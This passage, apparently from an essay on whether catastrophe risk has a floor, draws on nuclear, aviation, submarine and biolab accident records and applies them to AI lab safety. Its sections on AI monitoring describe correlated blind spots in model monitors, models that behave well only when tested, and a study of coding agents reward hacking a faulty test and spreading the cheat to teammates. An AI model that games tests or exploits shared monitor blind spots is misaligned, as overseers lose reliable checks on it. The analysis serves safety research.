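In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan compared the two theories using the history of the US nuclear arsenal. This case seemed to favor the reliability researchers, because no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and the military had the discipline, constant exercises and backup systems that their theory recommends. If Perrow's theory explained events better even there, that would count strongly in its favor.

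Sagan searched US national security archives for close calls. A review of *The Limits of Safety* lists his main cases, including the Cuban missile crisis, the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland, and the early warning system run by NORAD, the North American air defense command. During the missile crisis, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. On another occasion, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for the nuclear bombs on his aircraft.

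*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, describes other incidents of this kind. In 1961 a bomber dropped two four-megaton bombs over North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after every other safety system had failed. In November 1979, NORAD mistook an exercise tape for a real attack. Less than seven months later, a faulty computer chip caused another false report of a massive Soviet attack.

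Sagan sided with Perrow because the organizations did not behave as the reliability researchers would expect. In their theory, safety comes first and people learn from mistakes. Sagan found that safety competed with other aims, and that political maneuvering and cover-ups limited learning. Borrie gives the example of the Air Force, which in the 1970s resisted adding safety devices to warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons. The United States also kept its aging Titan missiles, which used hazardous liquid fuel, partly as bargaining chips for arms talks. In 1980 a technician dropped a tool that pierced one of these missiles. The missile exploded in its silo, but its warhead did not detonate.

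*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) reproduces the final judgment of Sagan's book. Sagan wrote that the military had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and he attributed the problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. He concluded that people who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it, and should not rely on a perfect record that never existed.

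The close calls show that several safeguards can fail together even in a disciplined, well-funded organization. They are better evidence of a practical floor than of a structural one. The Air Force could have bought the safety devices and retired the Titans sooner, but an organization with other priorities will leave some affordable safety work undone. Secrecy can also limit outsiders' knowledge of the risk, and for years public accounts made the safety record look much better than it was.

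La Porte replied in a 1994 article, "A Strawman Speaks Up". According to Bourrier, La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals and said the Berkeley work could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed and suggested that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied.

Perrow and Sagan disagree with the Berkeley group partly because they used different methods. Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents about failures, while the Berkeley group observed organizations when they were running well. Neither sample gives an accident rate for hazardous organizations in general. The main findings are compatible. Good practice can make accidents much rarer, but even organizations with many good practices come close to disaster.

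### How good practice decays

Organizations can also lose reliability. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's rocket joints, even though the design did not allow for such damage. Engineers and managers investigated and judged the risk acceptable. When the shuttle came back safely, their decision seemed sound, so they came to see the damage as normal and judged later damage against that new standard.

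Nobody has to break a rule or act recklessly for this to happen. Each safe flight is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it feels. NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle's 25th mission. If every flight had carried a 2% chance of disaster, the first 24 would still all have succeeded about 62% of the time. NASA came to treat the damaged seals as reassurance, when an organization preoccupied with failure would have treated them as a warning. Bourrier links the change partly to constant budget pressure, and notes that the Berkeley group never considered NASA a high reliability organization.

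Reliability can decay much faster than that. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced into a Japanese fishing boat. Roberts notes in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2003) that two crew members failed to question their commanding officer, although their jobs required it. Roberts thinks the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours.

In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and permanently lowers later hazards. That may be true of a better design, but a carrier crew that stops practicing loses its skill. When safety gains decay like this, a constant level of effort lowers risk only to a plateau. Suppose a lab adds two units of safety effort every year, each unit halves the risk, and half of the accumulated stock wears off annually. The stock then settles at four units, and the risk levels off at a sixteenth of its starting value. This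 plateau isn't a floor, though an observer might mistake it for one, because doubling the yearly effort would bring the stock to eight units and the risk to 1/256. The lab can always reduce the risk further by raising its yearly effort, but it has to sustain that effort to keep the risk from rising again.

### What an AI lab can copy

Dietterich argues that people and AI systems should together form high reliability organizations, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. He gives the example of police in South Wales, who used face recognition in 15 deployments and correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but also got 2,451 false alarms. A police force could handle that many false alarms with careful human checks, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who might be armed could not. A lab has the same problem if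 its AI agents work faster than staff can check them.

A lab could adopt several of the practices quickly. It could let any employee stop a training run without fear of punishment, circulate reports of odd model behavior to all its technical staff, and rehearse shutting down a misbehaving system. Managers can make all these changes, so a lab's failure to make them is not evidence of a structural floor.

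AI labs can copy the practices of high reliability organizations more easily than the conditions those organizations work under. An aircraft carrier has no commercial competitors, so it can suspend flights for an hour without losing customers. Competition tempts a lab to trade safety for performance, which a high reliability organization cannot readily do under Rochlin's criteria. Inspectors with the power to stop work at any lab would bring labs closer to the carriers' situation.

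Lack of experience is a more serious problem. The *Enterprise* crew could draw on 250,000 landings, all versions of the same task. A lab trains far fewer frontier models, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked. The practices should therefore work better against the lasting risk of running a model that staff already know than against the transitional risk of training a new one, which nobody can fully rehearse for.

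Carrier crews also get quick feedback, and preoccupation with failure works only if people can see the failures. If someone sets an arresting engine wrongly, the result is visible within seconds. But a misaligned model might behave well for months, or behave well only when it is being tested.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far a particular lab's safety culture has developed. Employees who criticize their company in public are not a random sample of the staff, and the company has an interest in presenting itself well. The Berkeley researchers spent three years following crews through training and deployment, and Sagan needed government archives to learn how many close calls the official histories had left out. To judge a lab with similar confidence, researchers would need to follow several models from training to release, with access to incident reports and junior staff.

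Cross-checking is the carrier practice that a lab can most easily automate, because one AI system can watch another around the clock and at any speed. On the *Enterprise*, cross-checks were valuable because different people in different places were unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. Two AI models trained in similar ways may share blind spots, in which case a second model would add much less safety than a second sailor. Dietterich and Maas both recommend using diverse models, and Dietterich would also let AI systems halt operations.

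## Experiments on whether safeguards fail independently

Using one AI model to check another is an example of defense in depth, in which a lab layers several safeguards so that a catastrophe can happen only if all of them fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, recommend this principle for AI and measure safety in "nines of reliability". A safeguard that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. They think that adversaries and unforeseen events make zero risk impossible, but that developers can keep adding nines.

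The argument that a lab can always reduce risk by adding another safeguard fails if the safeguards tend to miss the same actions. Suppose each safeguard misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If the misses are independent, two safeguards both miss 1 in 10,000, three all miss 1 in a million, and each further safeguard divides the risk by 100 again, so the risk has no floor.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

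In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several safeguards at once. O'Connor's *The Danger of Common Cause Failure* gives the example of Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, on which all three engines lost their oil because O-ring seals were missing. Having three engines protects a plane if one fails by chance, but not if the same maintenance mistake is made on all three.

Nuclear engineers have a simple model for this, the beta-factor model, which a risk assessment handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets out. Let Q be the probability that a given layer fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause common to all the layers. Then βQ is the probability that everything fails at once, and (1 − β)Q is the probability that the layer fails by itself. With n layers, the probability that all of them fail is approximately

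βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. The table shows the result when each layer fails 1 time in 100.

| Layers | All failures independent | 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

The fourth layer lowers the risk by less than 0.2%, and that figure leaves out the complexity it adds to the system, which is Perrow's objection. Shared causes produce only 5% of each layer's failures but more than 99% of the cases in which three layers fail together. An engineer who studied the layers one at a time could easily dismiss shared causes as a minor problem.

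The 5% is not an extreme assumption. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA presentation (Jones, 2025), estimates that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and concludes that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little reliability. The beta-factor model is crude, since it assumes that a shared cause always disables every layer. In its own plant models, the NRC separately estimates how often a failure disables two components, three components and so on, but its handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when data on shared failures are scarce.

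### How diversity lowers the floor

In this model, adding more layers of the same kind cannot reduce the probability of failure below βQ, but changing the layers can. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, separating and shielding the units, and not letting them share power, controls or a location.

Nuclear data give a rough idea of how much separation can reduce shared failures. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. Its analysts therefore provisionally multiply the usual common-cause figures by 0.1 when the components are in separate units. The same adjustment in the example would cut β from 5% to 0.5%, and the risk with three layers from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 20,000. The review was preliminary, and the database records events unit by unit, so it may miss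 some links between units.

Different designs can also share a weakness. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some backup feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others driven by a steam turbine, so losing either power source would not stop them all. In 1998 both types failed because of their packing, the material that seals the pump shaft.

Shared failures at American reactors have nevertheless become much rarer. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 32.8 common-cause events a year across the industry from 1997 to 2001 and 3.3 a year from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, which disable the whole group of components, fell from 5.0 to 0.5 a year. The counts fell in every period between, with no sign of a plateau. Some of the decline may come from components failing less often overall, but that lowers βQ too. Ma and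 colleagues mainly worry that analysts will soon have too few events to estimate the shared part well, which would limit what they know about the risk even as it kept falling.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure by having separate teams write the same program and putting the programs' outputs to a vote. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner. Someone proposed buying programs by mail order from hobbyists, expecting the voting to make up for the hobbyists' mistakes.

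Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working alone, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether an imaginary missile defense system should launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had checked thoroughly.

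Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. The reported statistics imply about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had not copied each other, and programs from different universities failed on the same tests. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

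Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusions to the one small problem they tested, and wrote that voting might still reach a required level of reliability with more programs.

Their data support that hope. No test made more than eight programs fail, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. The programs may have failed together partly because some inputs are hard for everybody, and shared difficulty has different consequences from the beta-factor model. Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard, and each program fails on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Two programs then fail together on 1 input in 400, a hundred times more often than if they were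 independent. But a third program lowers this to 1 in 800 and a fourth to 1 in 1,600. Shared difficulty therefore makes each added layer much less effective, but it creates a floor only if some inputs defeat every layer the designers could add.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Using five coding tools, 23 models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry tests. Across a million test cases, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, against 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Among 146 pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Many of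 the programs made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group could outvote. But a group still failed when two of its three programs made the same mistake, and the worst groups failed 419 times. As in 1986, a vote among all the programs would have been right every time, because 27 of the 48 never failed.

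The results are less encouraging for tasks that call for judgment or knowledge. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Part of that gap may exist because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

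In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Yet on 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

Those last two figures matter for how a lab combines its monitors. A majority vote ignores a correct warning from a single monitor. Letting any one monitor stop an action would use that warning, but would also cause more false alarms. If 15 monitors each wrongly stopped 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, together they would stop 14%.

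A panel of judges can also look far more reliable than it is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is

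k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Nine judges with a correlation (r) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more similar judges cannot raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. A single judge was wrong on about 325, so even a system that needed just one correct judge would have cut errors roughly sixfold. Nine independent judges would have cut them several thousandfold. The 51 items look like the cases that could create a floor of risk, although some are probably ambiguous sentences on which people also disagree. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

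Using models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. The three most closely correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family, prompt style nor training seed explained away the shared errors. Panels of people had roughly twice as many effective votes as Kohli's models. This suggests a human reviewer could add information that a tenth model would not, though Kohli did not test mixed panels.

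Shared errors also distort the grades one model gives another. Kim and colleagues used strong models to grade weaker ones and found that the graders overestimated the weaker models' accuracy, especially when both came from the same company. A grader that would give the same wrong answer will mark it correct. A lab that measures its safeguards this way could therefore underestimate how often they fail.

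### Cheating that spreads between agents

In all of these experiments, the models worked separately. Teams of AI agents read each other's work, so one agent's failure can cause another's.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the problem.

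Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may overstate the effect, because teams without a cheat may have had problems that were less tempting to cheat on. Vaid also ran a more controlled test by choosing what each agent saw. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1, an older model.

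The GPT-4.1 figures show how much contagion weakens the multiplication argument. If four agents each cheated 9% of the time independently, all four would cheat about once in 15,000 attempts. If the other three each cheated 86% of the time after seeing the first agent's cheat accepted, all four would cheat about once in 17 attempts.

Vaid next built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work, and planted one persistent cheat in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Most of those neighbors were not randomly assigned, so the networks alone are weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with controlled records.

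An AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. This is good news for labs that use a model to check its own copies, since the copies evidently do not always share blind spots, at least when the reviewer has a different job and the cheat is visible in the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw them cheated anyway, so the reviewer filtered out cheats but did not contain the behavior.

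When honest agents in the networks posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without the warnings. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than a GPT model, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

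### From the experiments to a lab

Cheating on a coding test is far from a catastrophe, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The agents were also workers rather than monitors, so the study does not show that monitors would corrupt each other in the same way. Its most general lesson is that an agent's failure rate when tested alone can be a very poor guide to its failure rate in a team.

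The studies of shared errors compare models doing the same job, such as answering an exam question or grading a sentence. A lab can combine safeguards that work in different ways, such as a model that monitors an agent's actions, a block on internet access and a person who approves large changes. A network block wouldn't share the monitor's reading errors, but both could fail together if one rushed administrator set them up. None of these experiments measured β for such a combination, so neither 5% nor Kohli's much higher correlation is an estimate for a lab.

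It is also unclear whether better models will raise or lower the floor. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors, which suggests a higher β, but the shared risk βQ can still fall if Q falls enough. For example, if each model missed 2% of dangerous actions instead of 10%, while the shared part of those misses doubled from 30% to 60%, the shared risk would fall from 3% to 1.2%. This assumes that dangerous actions stay equally hard to recognize, and more capable agents may produce harder ones. A misaligned agent that looked for actions every monitor would miss could also make the shared part much larger than tests on ordinary mistakes suggest.

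Testing can reveal a common cause that often makes safeguards fail together, but it cannot easily rule out a rare one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. A lab might show in a few thousand trials that each of three safeguards fails about once in 100 trials. To claim that all three fail together only once in a million trials, the lab would have to assume that almost none of those failures have a common cause.

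## Accident records of older hazardous industries

Airlines, power companies and navies have run hazardous technology long enough to have had accidents too rare to show up reliably in a few thousand trials. If risk tends to level off above zero, their records should show it.

### Commercial aviation

Arnold Barnett of MIT and a former student, Jan Reig Torra, calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it. The figures below come from *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, MIT News' account of their 2024 paper.

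| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell 39-fold, or about 7% a year, and roughly halved every decade without slowing. Barnett said the risk keeps dropping, even though people might expect it to reach an irreducible level. The series includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

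Flying is far safer in some countries than the world average. In the two groups of countries with the best records, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. That figure is uncertain, because Barnett and Reig Torra grouped countries by their past safety and because one crash in China caused 123 of the 153 deaths. If it is roughly right, other countries could cut the world's risk almost sixfold by matching those records, and any floor set by the technology of flight must be lower than 1 in 80 million.

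The latest industry figures show slower improvement. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. That was better than 2024 (1.42) but slightly worse than the five-year average (1.27). Eight of the accidents were fatal, and 394 people on board died. Over a longer period, the rate improved from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. This is an improvement by a factor of 1.6 in nine years, compared with about 1.9 if the rate had halved every decade. But the later period had only about 30 fatal accidents, so chance could easily explain the gap. According to MIT News, air travel deaths vary so much from year to year (12 in 2017 and 473 in 2018) that Barnett prefers to compare decades.

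The total accident count could also level off while flying gets safer. IATA counts an event without deaths as an accident if the damage exceeds $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. It has not adjusted the dollar threshold for inflation since 2005, so the count now includes milder events than it used to.

Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators, but does not test these explanations. IATA reports that airlines on its safety audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may reduce accidents, or well-run airlines may be more likely to sign up for it.

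### Nuclear power

Before a reactor starts running, engineers estimate how often its core will suffer serious damage. They list the sequences of failures that could cause it, estimate the frequency of each, and add up the frequencies. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) collected such predictions for three designs that companies had built or hoped to build in India. They were about 1 in 1.4 million per reactor per year for a French design, 1 in 2 million for an American one and 1 in 10 million for a Russian one. By then, the world's commercial reactors had suffered eight core-damage accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, or about one every 1,900 reactor-years.

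Raju concludes that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions. It does so for past reactors, but none of the eight damaged reactors was of the new designs. The NRC objects to worldwide averages because they treat all plants as identical, although plants differ in design and location and operators have kept improving them.

American operators' own estimates for their current plants are less extreme, ranging from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. US reactors of the usual type have had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 17%, so the American record can't settle whether the estimates are right. The worldwide record is harder to reconcile with such a low rate. Even if only four core melts are counted in 14,766 reactor-years,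 the chance of at least that many at this rate is under 1%. Either earlier and foreign reactors were more dangerous than American ones are now, or the American estimates are too low.

Raju uses the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan to show how a prediction can go badly wrong when it ignores common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components. The plant had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, 12 of them would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 at once.

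Researchers also disagree about which accidents to count. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's own body, recognizes three significant accidents in *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) adds a 1967 core melt in Scotland. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* includes any event that damaged a core.

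| Source | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | about 1 in 1,900 |

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents, because three reactors melted and each contributed reactor-years. The others count it as one, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. Both choices are defensible. Counting three is right for estimating how many reactors will melt, but treating the three as independent leads to too much confidence in the estimate. Even if Fukushima were counted as one accident, Raju's rate would be 1 in 2,500.

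Core melts are too rare to show a trend, so researchers have to include smaller accidents to find one. Rose and Sweeting analyzed a list of 99 accidents and found that the yearly accident rate per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. That is a decline of about 2% a year, much slower than in aviation. Total operating experience grew more than 150-fold over the same period. A second, much shorter list of incidents showed no clear improvement.

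*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) analyzes nuclear accidents that cost at least $20 million. The rate fell steeply until about the time of Chernobyl in 1986, then seemed to level off at 0.2 to 0.3% per reactor per year. There are too few accidents to tell whether this is a floor or a slow decline. The paper's average rate since 1990 implies about 37 accidents by 2014. If the rate had kept falling by 2% a year, about 21 of these would have come in the first half of the period and 16 in the second. Even with a constant rate, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

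Their findings on severity are more worrying. The median cost of these accidents fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterward, but the worst accidents became much worse relative to the rest. Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents in their database. The median may have fallen partly because small accidents were better reported after Three Mile Island. Still, the accident rate can fall while the risk of catastrophe falls much less, or not at all.

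### Submarines and the SUBSAFE program

In April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program to keep water out of its submarines and ensure that a flooding submarine can surface. SUBSAFE requires design reviews, tests on board, and objective evidence that every relevant part and material meets its specification, according to Cox's Navy history *H-019-3* (2018). The requirements changed 37 times in the first 11 years, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef.

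According to the same testimony, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost only one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, and has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification, which the *Scorpion* lacked.

The comparison probably exaggerates what the program achieved, because the earlier period includes primitive gasoline-powered boats and two world wars. On Cox's list, only three submarines sank while in service between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE: *Cochino*, *Stickleback* and *Thresher*. If the risk had stayed the same for those 18 years and the 60 that followed, the chance that at least three of the four losses would fall in the first 18 years would be about 4%. *Thresher* should arguably be left out, since the Navy started the program because of that loss, and any period that ends with a disaster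 looks worse than average. Without it, the chance that at least two of the other three losses would fall in the first 18 years is 14%. These calculations also ignore changes in fleet size.

SUBSAFE very likely helped, since it targeted a specific way of losing a submarine and no certified submarine has been lost that way. Other accidents continued. The Day's *Other findings from submarine accident data* reports 906 accidents involving American submarines from late 2004 through 2013. In 2005 the *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but could still surface. Sixty years without losing a certified submarine is compatible with either a low floor or a risk that is still falling.

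### Crewed spaceflight

NASA's space shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about one loss per 68 flights. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimate and 39% at the engineers'.

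NASA recalculated the risk of past Space Shuttle flights using what it had learned since, and put it at roughly 1 in 10 for the earliest flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If each of the first 24 flights carried a 1 in 10 risk, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing them all safely, so either it was lucky or the revised figure is somewhat too high.

On these figures, the shuttle became several times safer over 30 years, but it remained far more dangerous than an airliner. MIRI's reliability engineer writes that NASA now accepts a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, while the failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1%. The two numbers do not necessarily conflict, because the historical rate includes older vehicles. Crewed flights are so infrequent that it will take a long time to check whether a new spacecraft meets the 1 in 270 standard.

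### High-containment biology laboratories

Of these industries, laboratories that study dangerous pathogens most resemble AI labs. Their staff research something that could cause enormous harm if it escaped, and they sometimes make it more dangerous in order to understand it.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily. They used US records of four laboratory-acquired infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year, and assumed a 5 to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gave a 0.01 to 0.1% risk of a global outbreak per laboratory-year. Other records, from government laboratories, showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 full-time workers per year.

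Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such experiments, replied that a pandemic from this work should happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million. Much of the difference comes from how much Fouchier expected extra precautions in his laboratory, such as special equipment and vaccination, to reduce the risk. They surely do reduce it, but his estimate is reliable only if they do not fail together.

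Of the older hazardous industries, high-containment biological laboratories are the most like AI labs, but they have the least useful accident record. In 2003 and 2004, researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the SARS virus at work. The Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory, one of whom died. These cases show that the risk is not zero, but nobody can calculate a rate from them, because no international body collects accident reports and working hours from every high-containment laboratory. It is therefore impossible to say whether the escape rate has fallen, let alone whether it has leveled off.

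### Duffey and Saull's learning curve

The nuclear engineer Romney Duffey and the aviation safety specialist John Saull argue that accident rates in all industries follow the same curve. People learn from mistakes, so the rate falls as experience accumulates, but it approaches a minimum above zero because people never stop making mistakes. The formula is

λ(ε) = λₘ + (λ₀ − λₘ)e^(−kε)

Here ε is accumulated experience, such as the total number of flights or reactor-years, λ₀ is the accident rate at the start, λₘ is the minimum rate, and k measures how quickly people learn. The equation follows from assuming that, as experience accumulates, the accident rate falls in proportion to its distance above the minimum. Its curve has the same shape as that of a risk that levels off with safety effort, with experience in place of effort.

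Duffey and Saull put the minimum into the equation before looking at any data. Testing whether accident records require it means comparing the fit with that of a curve that has no minimum. Rose and Sweeting's analysis of reactors provides such a curve, since their model for the later years is Duffey and Saull's formula with the minimum, λₘ, set to zero. The model fitted the 99 accidents well, and its differences from the data showed no unusual pattern.

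Other curves would fit about as well. The rate fell from 1% to 0.4% while experience grew from 96 to 14,704 reactor-years, and at least three kinds of curve can pass through those two points:

- On Rose and Sweeting's curve, the rate halves again after about 13,000 more reactor-years, which is 30 years with 440 reactors.
- If each doubling of experience cuts the rate by the same percentage (12% in this case), the next halving takes about 650,000 reactor-years, or 1,500 years.
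- On Duffey and Saull's curve with a minimum of 0.35%, the next halving never comes.

The second curve has no floor, but nobody alive today would be able to tell it apart from a curve that does. It flattens because an industry's total experience doubles several times in its first few years, while a mature industry may need decades to double it once. A curve can therefore flatten for reasons other than a floor.

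The aviation record supports the idea of a minimum even less, because the accident rate shows no sign of flattening. Duffey and Saull's formula can still fit the data if its minimum rate, λₘ, is lower than the latest recorded rate, but that is true of any series that has not yet reached zero.

### Amalberti's plateau

René Amalberti, a French physician who studies human error, gave a different reason to expect a plateau in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001). Amalberti divided activities into three groups by their rate of disasters. Dangerous activities, such as mountaineering, have more than one disaster per 1,000 units of activity. Regulated ones, such as driving, have between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Ultra-safe ones, such as scheduled flights and nuclear power, have fewer than 1 in 100,000, but Amalberti expected their rate to stop falling at around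 1 in a million.

Methods that make a regulated system safe work poorly in an ultra-safe one. When accidents are common, investigators can find a broken part or a serious mistake and write a rule against it. When accidents are very rare, they tend to come from combinations of small events that are harmless by themselves, as in Perrow's theory, so reports of individual incidents are poor predictors of the next disaster. Managers also have to wait years to learn whether a new measure works. In the meantime they add rules and seldom remove old ones, until the rules are too numerous and rigid to follow. Staff who rarely see anything go wrong also get less practice at recovering from errors.

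Aviation is now safer than the level at which Amalberti expected it to stall, although these are plausible reasons for progress to slow. The risk of death per boarding fell about fivefold between 1998–2007 and 2018–2022, and IATA now counts one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. Amalberti's argument was mainly about adding more rules of the same kind, and airlines may have kept improving because they also made other changes, such as installing better warning systems. If so, a plateau lasts only until someone finds a new method.

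### How these industries learned, and whether AI labs can

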